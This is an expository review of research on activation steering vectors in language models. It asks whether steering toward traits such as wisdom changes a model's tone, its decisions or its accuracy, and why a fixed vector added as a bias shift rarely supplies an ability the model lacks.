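A trait score that starts near 100 cannot rise much. Zeng and colleagues found that many desirable traits start there. Their 53 traits cover clinicians talking to patients, teachers of young children, software agents carrying out tasks, and general style and temperament. They steered two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and recorded two numbers for each trait. The baseline B is the average trait score without steering. The gain Δ is the rise in that score when the coefficient goes from 0 to 2.5, averaged over the layers they tried. They then sorted the traits as follows:

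- **natural** if B is at least 70 and Δ is at most 10;
- **steerable** if B is below 70 and Δ is at least 10, with the score trending upward in at least one layer;
- **intractable** if B is below 70 and Δ is at most 10, or if the method produces no usable vector.

A trait whose score rises from 40 to 65 is steerable, one that rises from 85 to 90 is natural, and one that rises from 40 to 45 is intractable. A trait that rose from 75 to 90 would fit none of the definitions. The labels are fairly coarse. Moving the baseline cutoff by 5 points changed no labels, but moving the gain cutoff by 5 points changed up to ten labels in each model.

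| Domain | Qwen3-8B: natural / steerable / intractable | Average gain | gpt-oss-20b: natural / steerable / intractable | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 6 / 10 / 1 | 18.4 | 6 / 10 / 1 | 11.6 |
| General | 3 / 16 / 0 | 21.4 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 11.3 |
| Teacher | 6 / 2 / 0 | 8.1 | 7 / 1 / 0 | 3.7 |
| Agent | 9 / 0 / 0 | 3.8 | 9 / 0 / 0 | 2.4 |

(gpt-oss-20b has one general trait fewer because it refused to write the examples for it.)

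Epistemic humility, empathy and trustworthiness were natural in both models, as were all nine agent traits, which include being resourceful, adaptable and aware of context. The traits that rose most in Qwen3-8B were hyperbole (42 points), impoliteness (41), rigid adherence to protocol (39) and hallucination (39), while trustworthiness rose by 0.1 points. Steering toward a desirable trait sometimes lowered its score, as in gpt-oss-20b, where the empathy vector lowered empathy by 8 points.

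Zeng and colleagues also asked a psychologist, who had not seen the results, which of the 17 clinician traits were desirable. The psychologist chose seven, including all six that were natural in both models. None of the other ten was natural. This is one person's judgement, but it suggests that training had already given the models the manner an expert would want, and that steering would mostly move them away from it.

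The ceiling does not seem to be a quirk of one judge, since *PERSONA* reports it with three different judge models for traits that a model's training had encouraged. It is probably not limited to small models either. Lu and colleagues compared 240 trait vectors with the default activations of three larger models, which have 27 to 70 billion weights. The closest traits included "calm" and "methodical" for Gemma 2 27B, "pensive" and "meticulous" for Qwen 3 32B, and "strategic", "patient" and "diplomatic" for Llama 3.3 70B. The list reads much like a description of a wise adviser, although it is based on similarities between directions, not on trait scores.

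"Wise" would therefore probably be natural too. If a model already scored 85 out of 100, even a perfect vector could add only 15 points, and raising the coefficient further might produce a caricature. Lu and colleagues found that pushing a model far from its default character often produced mystical, theatrical prose, which some judges might mistake for wisdom.

### What the judge can see

A model that scores near the ceiling may still have much to learn. Zeng and colleagues define epistemic humility partly as "calibrated uncertainty", which means that about 70% of the claims a model makes with 70% confidence should be true. Calibration cannot be judged from a single answer.

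In one test question, someone who has felt down for months and cannot concentrate asks whether this is depression or something else. A model could give the humble-sounding reply that it might be depression, poor sleep or a thyroid problem, and that only a doctor can tell. If it gave the same reply to a person with textbook depression and to one whose other symptoms clearly pointed to a thyroid problem, its uncertainty would not depend on the evidence. The judge could not have detected this, because it rated answers one at a time and had no diagnoses to check them against.

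The agent traits have a similar problem. In one question, the deadline is close and another agent has stopped work because the instructions were ambiguous. The model must say how it would proceed. A good description of a resourceful plan earns a high score, although the model never has to carry the plan out.

So the ceiling limits the score more than the ability. A model with a humility score of 95 might still be badly calibrated. But the score would be useless for finding a vector that improves calibration, because a helpful vector and a harmful one could both leave the score at about 95.

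Zeng and colleagues checked their judge, gpt-oss-20b, against GPT-4.1-mini on only three traits, which included hallucination and sycophancy but not humility. The two gave similar results. Their judge was also one of the two models under study, so it rated some of its own answers.

### Some styles are hard to steer too

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested steering vectors for 36 stylistic preferences in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each preference, they chose the layer and coefficient that gave the highest trait score while keeping average coherence at 75 or above.

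In both models, the ten easiest styles to steer included formal tone, informal tone, step-by-step layout, bullet points, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. The ten hardest included rhyme, screenplay format, question-and-answer format, the style of a tweet, third-person narration and conditional expressions ("if this, then that"). Subbiah and colleagues suggest that the easy styles resemble what the models often write anyway and affect the whole text, while the hard ones are less conventional or matter more in some places than others, as rhyme does at the ends of lines.

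This complicates the prediction about tendencies and competences. Rhyming takes skill, but third-person narration takes very little and was still hard to steer. Whether a trait can spread evenly over a text may matter as much as whether it takes skill.

Both considerations make it harder to steer a model toward wisdom. A formal tone and an orderly layout make advice look considered, and they are among the easiest traits to add. But the substance of advice often lies in its conditionals. For example, the woman with the half-restored van should sell it today unless she has good reason to think it would fetch far more when finished. The "unless" has to appear at a particular point in the reply and introduce the right condition.

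Subbiah and colleagues built and tuned their steering vectors on short general questions. Many of the vectors worked less well when the model had to summarise a document or write an email, but the one for tweet style became much stronger. The researchers used a different judge for the new tasks, which may account for some of the change.

### Steering toward several traits at once

Since Johnson and colleagues define wisdom as a suite of abilities, one could try adding a vector for each ability instead of one vector for "wise". Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of their general traits. Both traits were steerable in 120 pairs. Of these, both traits stayed strong in 35, one suppressed the other in 45, and both scores dropped by more than 20 points in 40. The scores never both dropped this far if at least one trait was natural.

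Subbiah and colleagues combined styles that were meant to go together, but adding a second vector still lowered the average trait score by 16 to 40 points, depending on the model and the method of combining the vectors. With four vectors, most methods produced no net expression of the styles. Vectors for humility and perspective seeking might interfere with each other less, but if so, it is probably because an assistant already shows those traits without steering.

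### Professions as a test of competence

Steering a model toward a profession can test whether a vector conveys manner or knowledge, because a lawyer, for example, has a recognisable manner and also knows the law. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B toward six occupations, including a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law. The share of answers that a judge considered coherent and fully in role rose from 9.3% to 32.0%. Random vectors of the same size had no detectable effect.

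On questions outside the occupation's own field, steering did about as well as a prompt describing the role (27.3% against 25.6%). On questions within the field, where expertise should show most, steering scored 55.6% and the prompt 80.0%. This gap is consistent with the vector carrying more of the manner than of the expertise. But the prompt also described how such a person reasons about their own field, which Sampedro Mazon and colleagues suggest may explain the gap. The judge also rated how well the model played the role, not whether its legal answers were right.

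In *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour*, Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio (2025) built vectors for 29 roles, mostly professions, and measured their effect on accuracy in multiple-choice exams. In Qwen-7B-Chat, the "doctor" vector raised accuracy on 241 medical questions from 62% to about 65%, or roughly seven more correct answers. Tripling the vector's strength eliminated the gain. The "psychologist" vector did not improve accuracy in psychology. The "mathematician" vector raised accuracy in mathematics from 24% to 30%, but guessing among four options would give 25%, and the "electronics technician" vector did just as well.

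Even these gains are probably overstated, because Potertì and colleagues chose the best layer and token position for each vector using the same questions they used to report its accuracy. They also checked whether the helpful vectors represented the intended roles. They steered the model, asked it what a meaningless symbol represented, and had a second model check the reply for signs of the profession. Across seven models, only 16% of the vectors that had raised accuracy passed. The check is crude, but it gives no reason to think that the vectors that make a model sound most like a doctor are the ones that help it answer medical questions.

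### Small models, poor pairs and single layers

These results may reflect clumsy steering, and a better vector in a better model might still convey competence. Bas and Novak tried only layer 15 and acknowledge that other layers might suit other behaviours. Zeng and colleagues found that the best layer was usually layer 20 in one model and layer 15 in the other. They averaged their gains over several layers, so some traits must respond better at their best layer than the averages suggest.

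However, a wider search does not always help. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues also tried to steer Llama 3.1 8B, the model Bas and Novak had used. In an exploratory search, they tested 103 combinations of layers and strengths, and none raised the average role score above its unsteered level, whereas 37 of 70 combinations did in Qwen.

Unreliable vectors don't explain the weak effect either. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues extracted each role's vector 30 times, and the results agreed closely. Every Llama vector was also closer to the average for its own role than to the average for any other. Yet at the setting chosen for the main test, the vectors raised the share of successful answers by only 7 percentage points, and only when the model always picked its most probable next word. A vector for speaking French, built in the same way, worked in Qwen but failed in Llama, so the problem was not specific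 to professions. Some of the poor scores that Bas and Novak report for professions may therefore come from the model. But the choice of contrast may also matter. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues contrasted each role with the model's default behaviour, and they note that Chen and colleagues had steered the same Llama model by contrasting a trait with its opposite.

Model size is harder to rule out, because the surveys used models with 7 to 20 billion weights, and the best current models are far more capable. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a personality questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, then used the scores to find a direction for each of five traits. Steering along the extraversion direction changed which statements the model chose to describe itself, such as "I make friends easily" or "I don't talk a lot". But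 steering had little visible effect on open-ended answers, and when the prompt described a character, it no longer affected the choice of statements either.

That contrasts with the 90.8 that Bas and Novak report for personality traits in a much smaller model, but the methods differed. Frising and Balcells added their vectors only at the last token of the question, not throughout the answer, and they judged the open-ended answers by reading them rather than scoring them. Their result does not show that large models resist steering, but it also does not support the hope that size alone would make steering work better.

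## Do decisions change when the tone changes?

A trait score describes how an answer reads. To learn whether steering changes a model's decisions, researchers have to record the decisions themselves, such as how much money the model gives away or which option it picks in an exam. Several groups have done this, but apparently none has tested a vector for "wise", "prudent" or "good judgement". The closest evidence concerns altruism, forgiveness, scepticism and diplomacy.

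Suppose a vector makes a model sound more cautious, and the woman with the half-restored van asks it for advice. The model might lean toward whichever course seems safer. It might recommend the same course as it would have without the vector, in more careful words. Or the steering might disrupt its reasoning, so that it gets the arithmetic wrong. Experiments have produced all three outcomes. Even when the model's choice becomes more cautious along with its tone, the choice isn't necessarily better, because the safe course is sometimes a mistake.

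### Altruism and forgiveness in games

Sun and Zhang raised gifts from $15 to as much as $55 in the Dictator Game, one of six economic games they gave to Qwen 2.5-7B. In this game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give a second player, who has no say. In the Ultimatum Game, the second player can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. In the Trust Game, the money the model sends triples before it reaches the second player, who decides how much to return. In the Apology Game, the model has cost the second player $100 and chooses how much to pay in compensation. The other two are the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player cooperates or defects, and a fishing game, where the stock collapses if the players catch more than 100 fish in total.

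Sun and Zhang measured the results in three ways. GPT-4.1-mini rated each answer from 0 to 100 for altruism. It also extracted the decision from the answer, for example the number of dollars given. The remaining measure was the projection h · v, which shows how far the answer's average activation h lies along the altruism vector v. The projection is informative when a prompt has changed the model's behaviour, but much less so under steering. If one reads the activation just after adding the vector, then

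(h + αv) · v = h · v + α|v|²

and the projection rises with α whatever the model goes on to write.

Altruism steering changed both the model's choices and the reasons it gave for them. Offers rose in the Ultimatum and Apology games, and the model cooperated more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Dictator Game, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer at a steering coefficient of −3 and almost never at 3, while "kind" went from never to about once per answer. Steering away from altruism worked less well. Below a coefficient of −2, the model began to offer more money again in two of the games.

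In the Apology Game, the altruism rating tripled between coefficients of 0 and 5, but the offer rose by only half. This is weak evidence that the altruistic language was empty talk. Answers become less coherent at such high coefficients, which is why Sun and Zhang rely mostly on values up to 3. The offer also had a limit of $100, so it could not have tripled if it started above $33.

The forgiveness experiment is more informative. Sun and Zhang built a forgiveness vector in the same way and tested it in eight scenarios, with steering coefficients of at most 3. In two scenarios, the model played the Trust Game with someone who had previously returned nothing. In another, a punishment game, another player had taken $15 too much from a shared pool, and the model could pay $5 to make that player lose $15. Steering toward forgiveness raised the forgiveness ratings in every game. But the model's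 choices became less forgiving in the Trust Game, the punishment game and a game about choosing a partner.

The answers in the Trust Game suggest why. Without steering, the model tended to sympathise with the other player's difficulties and dwell on what it might gain by investing. With strong steering, it wrote about rebuilding confidence in careful steps and sent about $30 as a measured sign of trust. The judge rated these answers as highly forgiving. One instruction used to build the vector told the model to advocate "rebuilding relationships even after significant trust violations". The vector may have carried over this talk of rebuilding, which suits a gradual approach and so leads the model to send less money.

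This is very close to what one would expect from a "wise" vector. The steered answers are measured, focus on the long term and avoid extremes, and a judge asked about wisdom would probably rate them highly too. The decision is a single number among many sentences of reflection, so a judge can easily give it too little weight.

However, sending $30 may have been sensible, because it limited the possible loss to that amount. The model profits only if the other player returns more than a third of the tripled sum, and this player had returned nothing before. The experiment shows that a trait score can rise while the behaviour the trait is named after declines, but it can't show whether the model's judgement improved, because the games have no correct answers.

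It also involved only one small model, and GPT-4.1-mini was the judge at every stage, which Sun and Zhang acknowledge could be circular. This problem is more likely to affect the ratings than the choices. A judge is unlikely to misread a dollar amount, so the rise in gifts is fairly reliable.

### Choices that shift in one direction

Other experiments confirm that steering can change choices considerably. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a vector derived from the Dictator Game that also changed the model's choices in other games. In the Trust Game, the model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with the vector and 2.8% with the vector reversed.

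Attitudes to risk are closer to prudence. The agents in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) chose between a safe option and a risky one. Unsteered agents switched to the risky option when its reward reached about 125 tokens. Moderately steered agents began to switch at about 75 tokens, and more strongly steered agents at 65 to 70.

Steering can also make a model more cautious. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that steering toward fear made models choose a sure gain over a lottery more often. The researchers described each model's choices with an exponent ρ, which fell below 1 under fear. Suppose a gain of x dollars is worth x^ρ to the model, and it can have $40 for certain or a 50% chance of $100. With ρ at 1, the lottery is worth 50 and the sure gain 40, so the model chooses the lottery. With ρ at 0.5 (an invented value), the lottery is worth 0.5 × √100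 = 5 and the sure gain √40 ≈ 6.3, so the model takes the $40.

If the goal is to maximize the average payoff, fear has cost the model $10. If the prize were $60, the lottery would be worth only $30 on average, and taking the $40 would be right, but the model would have done that without steering. Fear would improve the choices of a model that gambled too readily and worsen those of one that was already too careful. A prudent adviser has to tell the two lotteries apart, and a general shift toward caution does not help with that.

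*Persona Matters* found the same pattern in grading, using steered models to mark short answers from simulated school students. Models steered toward "good" or "optimistic" gave higher marks, and those steered toward "evil" or "impolite" gave lower ones. In gpt-oss-20b, steering away from "evil" raised the average mark by 0.233 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shift was roughly the same for every type of student, whereas better judgement would have raised marks that were too low and lowered those that were too high.

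Steering may also change choices more easily when no answer is clearly right. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), vectors for different moral perspectives changed which action a model preferred in dilemmas. But accuracy stayed the same at every coefficient on two ethics subtests with answer keys, one about duty and one about justice. The paper reports that steering improved accuracy on a third subtest, though, about commonsense morality.

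### New wording, same answer

The vectors for "Skeptic" and "Judge", two of the roles that Lu and colleagues extracted, are probably the closest in name to good judgement. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used them to make Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B less sycophantic. They asked the models 300 philosophical questions, each with a user's stated opinion and two possible answers, one matching that opinion. Without steering, Gemma chose the matching answer 59.7% of the time and Qwen 84%.

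Both vectors, and one for "Devil's Advocate", made both models agree less often. In Gemma, the "Skeptic" vector lowered the rate of agreement by 9.6 percentage points, slightly more than a vector built to reduce sycophancy (8.9). The result is less clear for Qwen, because random vectors of the same size also made it agree less, and the role vectors' effects were not much larger. Disagreeing more often is better judgement only if users are wrong more often than the models originally disagreed with them, and this can't be checked on the philosophical questions because they have no settled answers.

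In some of Kelkar and colleagues' examples, the tone changes but the decision doesn't. A user posing as John Locke asked Gemma to evaluate his view that all knowledge comes from experience. Without steering, Gemma flattered him and agreed. With the "Skeptic" vector, it wrote "I must respectfully disagree", but when it had to pick one of the two answers, it picked the same one as it had without steering. Similarly, when a user claimed that water is a chemical element, Qwen corrected the mistake with or without steering, and the vector only added the same polite phrase. Qwen gave the right fact for all 16 factual claims in the test without steering, so the test could only show whether steering made its answers worse. It also gave the right fact for all 16 under either vector.

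Even vectors named for opposing theories can produce the same text. Xu and Sun compared the answers that their Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced for the same dilemma, with the model always choosing its most probable next word. At the stronger of two settings, between a twentieth and a third of the pairs were identical word for word, depending on the model. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all the identical answers differed from what the model wrote without steering, so both vectors had changed the answer in the same way. When prompts named the two theories instead, the answers were never identical.

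Something similar happens when a prompt gives the model a character to play. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in simulated stories, includes a character called Isolde Varne, whose persona puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. At a point where this called for force, she made a more cautious choice, and so did the model when the researchers removed her persona. Characters could describe their personas accurately in interviews and still make the decisions the model would have made without a persona.

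In *ANIMASK*, the model's default choice already fitted the persona at about 75% of the decision points, so a choice that fits the persona is weak evidence that the persona caused it. Similarly, finding out whether a "wise" vector is responsible for a model's sound advice requires comparing that advice with what the model would have said without the vector.

### When answers get worse

Exam questions have correct answers, so researchers can use them to check whether steering harms a model's performance. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. A user describes a behaviour in ordinary language, and the tool generates examples with and without that behaviour. It then uses a sparse autoencoder to find internal features that distinguish the two sets, and changes the values of those features while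 the model writes.

Sprejer and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, including "diplomatic and balanced" and "skeptical and analytical". They took 171 multiple-choice questions, three from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. Two Llama models reasoned in writing before answering. GPT-4o-mini rated the reasoning from 1 to 5 for the requested behaviour and for coherence, and the researchers checked the answers against an answer key.

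| Model | Measure | No request | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| | Behaviour | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| | Coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 70B | Accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |
| | Behaviour | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| | Coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

Steering raised the behaviour score more than a prompt asking for the same behaviours did, but it lowered accuracy by about 18 points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger one. The prompt did not lower accuracy.

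The losses in accuracy differed greatly between behaviours. When steered toward "diplomatic and balanced", the smaller model still answered 60.8% of questions correctly, about six fewer out of 171 than without steering, which could be chance. Sprejer and colleagues describe the losses for "skeptical and analytical" as relatively modest too. Without steering, the reasoning about exam questions already showed both behaviours strongly, scoring 4.0 to 4.6 for the diplomatic one and 3.9 to 4.7 for the analytical one. Steering could therefore add little, as with the traits in the surveys that assistants already express. There is no sign that a more balanced manner led to more correct answers.

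Accuracy fell most for behaviours that the models did not show by default. In the smaller model, it fell to 33.3% for "emotional" and 32.2% for "humorous". It fell to 24.7% for "educational and accessible", about the 25% expected from guessing among four options, even though a clear explanation should be compatible with a correct answer. When Sprejer and colleagues added a prompt asking for the same behaviour, accuracy rose to 50.9%.

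Part of the damage may have been to the writing rather than to the model's ability to choose. Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, which was often missing from incoherent responses. The least coherent responses were right 30% to 35% of the time, and the most coherent 70% to 90%. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that steering disrupts the computations behind accurate reasoning, which is plausible, but hard questions could also make a model both less coherent and less accurate. They tested one commercial tool at its default strength, so a gentler setting might have done less harm. MMLU also mostly tests knowledge, so a model could score lower on it while getting better at weighing difficult decisions.

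Steering by other methods has also reduced accuracy. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, strengthened or suppressed individual neurons linked to five personality traits in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. All ten settings, high and low for each trait, lowered accuracy on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Low extraversion lowered it most, by 39.5 points on average. All ten settings also made the models better at following instructions about format and content. Since both high and low conscientiousness made the models worse at reasoning, conscientiousness itself is unlikely to be the cause.

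The answer-writing experiment in *Persona Matters* supports the same conclusion. For many traits, steering in either direction lowered the quality of a small model's answers to school questions. Even "serious" and "factual" lowered it, although both sound like qualities a teacher would want. Quality fell much more on literature questions than on science questions, where the facts leave less room for interpretation. But Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, showed no statistically significant change. Chen, Wang and colleagues likewise found much weaker effects on reasoning in models with 14 billion weights than in those with 7 billion, so some of this damage may be specific to small models.

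A loss of accuracy can also come from the requested behaviour itself. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) used a prompt, with no steering, to make research agents more humble about conflicting evidence. On one benchmark, GPT-5's score for escalating conflicts rose from 1.6 to 60.7, while its accuracy fell from 30.1 to 23.2. An agent that escalates a conflict may be giving up a correct answer or avoiding a confident mistake, so one would need to know which questions it escalated to tell whether its judgement had improved.

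### Steering against bad judgement

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), Yap trained a vector for "risk calibration", defined as an appetite for new approaches, wider tasks and uncertainty rather than as prudence. A simple statistical model could predict this trait well from the agent's internal features. Yet steering with the vector made the agent ask the user fewer questions without taking other actions instead. It used no tools in 70% of scenarios, compared with 38% without steering. A vector for eagerness to use tools, a trait that the internal features predicted equally well, did make the agent act more. A model can therefore represent something about risk that researchers can detect but cannot use to improve its choices.

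The most hopeful evidence comes from steering models away from known errors. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, studied errors such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number distorts an estimate, and the sunk-cost fallacy, which would lead the van's owner to keep spending because she has already spent £9,000. They built vectors from prompts that encouraged or discouraged relying on a mental shortcut. Steering with them reduced the share of biased responses by 26% to 32%. Llama 3.3 70B lost almost nothing on other benchmarks, but Qwen2.5-72B lost up to 19 points when steered against errors of judgement.

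For the judgement tasks, Huang and colleagues compared each answer with the one the same model gave when the question contained nothing to trigger the bias. An answer can match that baseline and still be wrong. If a model estimates a disease's prevalence at 40% without an anchor and 60% with one, steering it back to 40% removes the bias, but the true figure may be 5%.

*From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) also reports that strengthening a single internal feature for conscientiousness raised a model's scores on tasks involving responsibility, ethics and impulse control. The conscientious option is presumably often the right one on these tasks, so a model could do better by leaning toward it every time. A stronger test would include cases where the most dutiful or restrained choice is a mistake.

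## Why can a fixed vector not supply an ability the model lacks?

In the experiments on risk, steering made models gamble more or gamble less, but nothing suggests that it made them better at telling good bets from bad ones. The usual explanation is that a steering vector can only act on abilities the model already has. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes steering vectors as amplifiers that strengthen or suppress existing capabilities but do not add new knowledge.

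The arithmetic of steering shows why it is mostly true that a fixed vector cannot supply an ability the model lacks. But in some networks constant shifts alone can produce almost any behaviour, so the claim is not a mathematical law and needs more careful wording than it usually gets.

### The same shift for every input

Most calculations inside a transformer layer have the form Wh + b. Here W is a table of weights that multiplies the activation h, and b, the bias, is a list of constants that the layer adds whatever the input. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, point out that steering fits into this formula as a change of bias:

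Wh + (b + αv)

Steering leaves the weights in W unchanged, while fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, changes them. A change ΔW moves the result by ΔWh, which differs from one input to the next. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power, builds ΔW from two much smaller tables, B and A, but its effect still depends on h.

| Method | What it changes | Shift in the result |
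|---|---|---|
| Steering | Bias | αv, the same for every input |
| LoRA | Weights | BAh, which depends on the input |
| Fine-tuning a whole layer | Weights and bias | ΔWh + Δb, which depends on the input |

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's processing to a path across a landscape. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting changes where the path starts, and steering deflects the path along the way. In this comparison, steering can change the model's route only within the landscape that already exists.

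Let f stand for everything that the layers above the steered one compute from h, up to the model's output scores. For a small coefficient,

f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + αJ(h)v

Here J is the same table of output sensitivities as in the argument that different vectors can get the same trait score. It depends on h, so it differs between inputs. The steered output is roughly the unsteered output plus a correction that combines J(h) with the push αv, which is the same for every input.

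This is why a fixed vector can have different effects on different questions, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) also notes. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work out the sensitivity for a simple layer that computes W₂φ(W₁h), where φ acts on each hidden unit separately:

J(h) = W₂D(h)W₁

D(h) lists how responsive each hidden unit is to the current input. If φ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged, D(h) has a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. A small added vector therefore passes only through the units that the input has activated. Since a question about a loan and one about chest pain activate different units, the same vector has a different effect on each.

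But all of this variation comes from the model's existing weights. The researcher chooses v and α, while earlier training fixed f and J. So steering can change which of the model's computations run and how strongly, but not the computations themselves.

The approximation holds only for small coefficients. As Xu and colleagues increased the coefficient, the models' preference for text with the target trait rose almost linearly at first, then levelled off. Valid answers also became less likely, much as coherence fell in Bas and Novak's survey. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong steering moves activations outside the region they occupied during training, so the later layers no longer handle them reliably. They found the same curves for LoRA and for fine-tuned layers, so excessive strength is a danger with all three methods.

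### Two models that bet badly

A simple example shows when a constant shift can correct a decision. Each of four bets costs $10, and a bet is worth taking if its average winnings (the chance of winning times the prize) are more than $10.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings | Worth taking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | $20 | $18 | Yes |
| B | 0.2 | $20 | $4 | No |
| C | 0.5 | $40 | $20 | Yes |
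| D | 0.1 | $40 | $4 | No |

The first model uses only the prize. It takes a bet if the prize plus some constant is positive, and steering can set that constant to any value. But A and B have the same prize, so the model must take both or refuse both, although only one is worth taking. The same is true of C and D. The model therefore gets 2 of 4 right under any constant shift. A bold shift makes it take all four bets and a cautious shift makes it refuse all four, so each gets a different two bets wrong.

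The second model takes a bet when this unit is positive:

ReLU(chance × prize − 30)

Before ReLU, the four values are −12, −26, −10 and −26. All are negative, so the unit outputs 0 each time, and the model refuses every bet and also gets 2 of 4 right. Adding 20 to the unit's input changes its outputs to 8, 0, 10 and 0. The model then takes A and C, refuses B and D, and gets all four right.

The first model lacks the computation, whereas the second has it switched off. You could not tell this difference from their answers. If the first model's constant is −50, both refuse the same four bets and get the same score.

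The size of the shift also matters. In the second model, a shift of 10 or less changes nothing, one between 12 and 26 gives a perfect score, and anything larger makes the model take all four bets, which returns the score to 2 of 4. The small-coefficient formula misses the improvement. It predicts that steering will do nothing, because the unit is inactive on every bet and so has zero sensitivity. Most current models use smoother activation functions than ReLU, so their inactive units still respond slightly. Even so, activating a dormant computation may take a shift well beyond the range where the approximation holds, and strong shifts make text incoherent.

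Fine-tuning can rescue the first model. Suppose that training gives the chance of winning a weight of 100, so that the model takes a bet when

prize + 100 × chance − 70

is positive. The four values are 40, −30, 20 and −20, and all four decisions are right. This is a cruder rule than multiplying, and it would fail on some other bets. But it treats A and B differently, which no change of constant could achieve.

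### Random networks with learned biases

A network can learn a lot by changing only its biases, even though each bias is a constant. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* for a network with one hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed, so that training can adjust only the bias of each hidden unit. For any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, and any desired accuracy, a wide enough network of this kind can almost certainly approximate the function.

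A network with random weights has no abilities in any ordinary sense, yet the right list of constants can make it compute nearly anything. This counts against the claim that steering only brings out what a model already has.

The proof starts with a small, fully trained network that can approximate the function. For each unit of that network, a large enough random layer will contain, by chance, a unit with almost the same weights. The biases then push all the other units down so far that they stay inactive, and the remaining units behave like the small network. So the biases work as switches, as the shift of 20 did in the second betting model, and select a computation from the layer's many random units.

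Williams and colleagues describe their proof as an existence result that greatly overestimates the width needed. In one experiment, they gave a network with 32,000 hidden units the same random weights for seven image classification tasks and trained only a separate list of biases for each. On most tasks, the results were close to those of a fully trained network of the same size, although training had adjusted 32,000 numbers instead of about 25 million.

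The fixed weights still limit what the network can learn. Williams and colleagues also trained biases in recurrent networks, which feed their own state back into themselves, to produce a regular oscillation. When the random weights were too weak, the network reproduced the first peak and then went flat. Networks learned the oscillation however weak their initial weights were if training could change all the weights.

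A steering vector also has much less freedom than these biases. The theorem needs a separate bias for every hidden unit. Steering adds v to the residual stream, which shifts the next layer's hidden units by W₁v. A transformer layer usually has several times as many hidden units as the residual stream has numbers, so one can't choose each unit's shift independently, and a vector that switches on a useful unit will disturb others. Williams and colleagues found their biases by training on correct answers, which aren't used to make a "wise" vector.

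### Trained vectors that come close to fine-tuning

Adila and colleagues seem to offer a more practical counterexample. They tested a form of steering on four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using six benchmarks of reading, common sense, mathematics and nested list operations. Its average accuracy came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning, though it trained at most 0.04% as many parameters.

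However, their method does not add a fixed vector. It replaces h with

h + W₂φ(W₁h)

where W₁ and W₂ are new, small tables learned from examples. The shift depends on h, so it belongs with LoRA in the comparison above. An adjustment of this kind could repair the first betting model by adding 100 × chance to the number that the model reads, provided that the chance is present somewhere in the activation.

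Even this flexible adjustment is not equivalent to fine-tuning. A layer outputs the sum of its input and what it computes from that input. Adila and colleagues adjust the whole sum, while fine-tuning the layer's weights changes only the computed part. They show that the two methods can express different functions, and combining them improved on either alone by up to 3.8%.

A less prominent result in the same paper is harder to answer. Adila and colleagues also trained fixed vectors, one at every layer, and compared them with the smallest version of their input-dependent adjustment. The table shows how many percentage points each method fell short of full fine-tuning, on average.

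| Model | Fixed vectors | Smallest input-dependent adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Fixed vectors came within 5 points of full fine-tuning in every model, and in one model they did slightly better than shifts that depend on the input. The gaps were larger on some individual tasks. With Qwen, fixed vectors scored 65.3% on nested list operations, while full fine-tuning scored 77.1%. But the small input-dependent adjustment scored only 63.6%, so using a fixed vector does not explain the gap.

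These results show that a fixed vector can change more than a model's tone, but the vectors may not have supplied a missing ability, since fine-tuning may not have done so either. The comparison does not include the models' accuracy before training, so it is unclear how much they had to learn. In a separate experiment with input-dependent adjustments, training raised a small model's score on school mathematics problems from 10.2% to about 84%. That model had already learned to imitate the reasoning of a much stronger one, so most of the gain probably came from eliciting abilities it already had.

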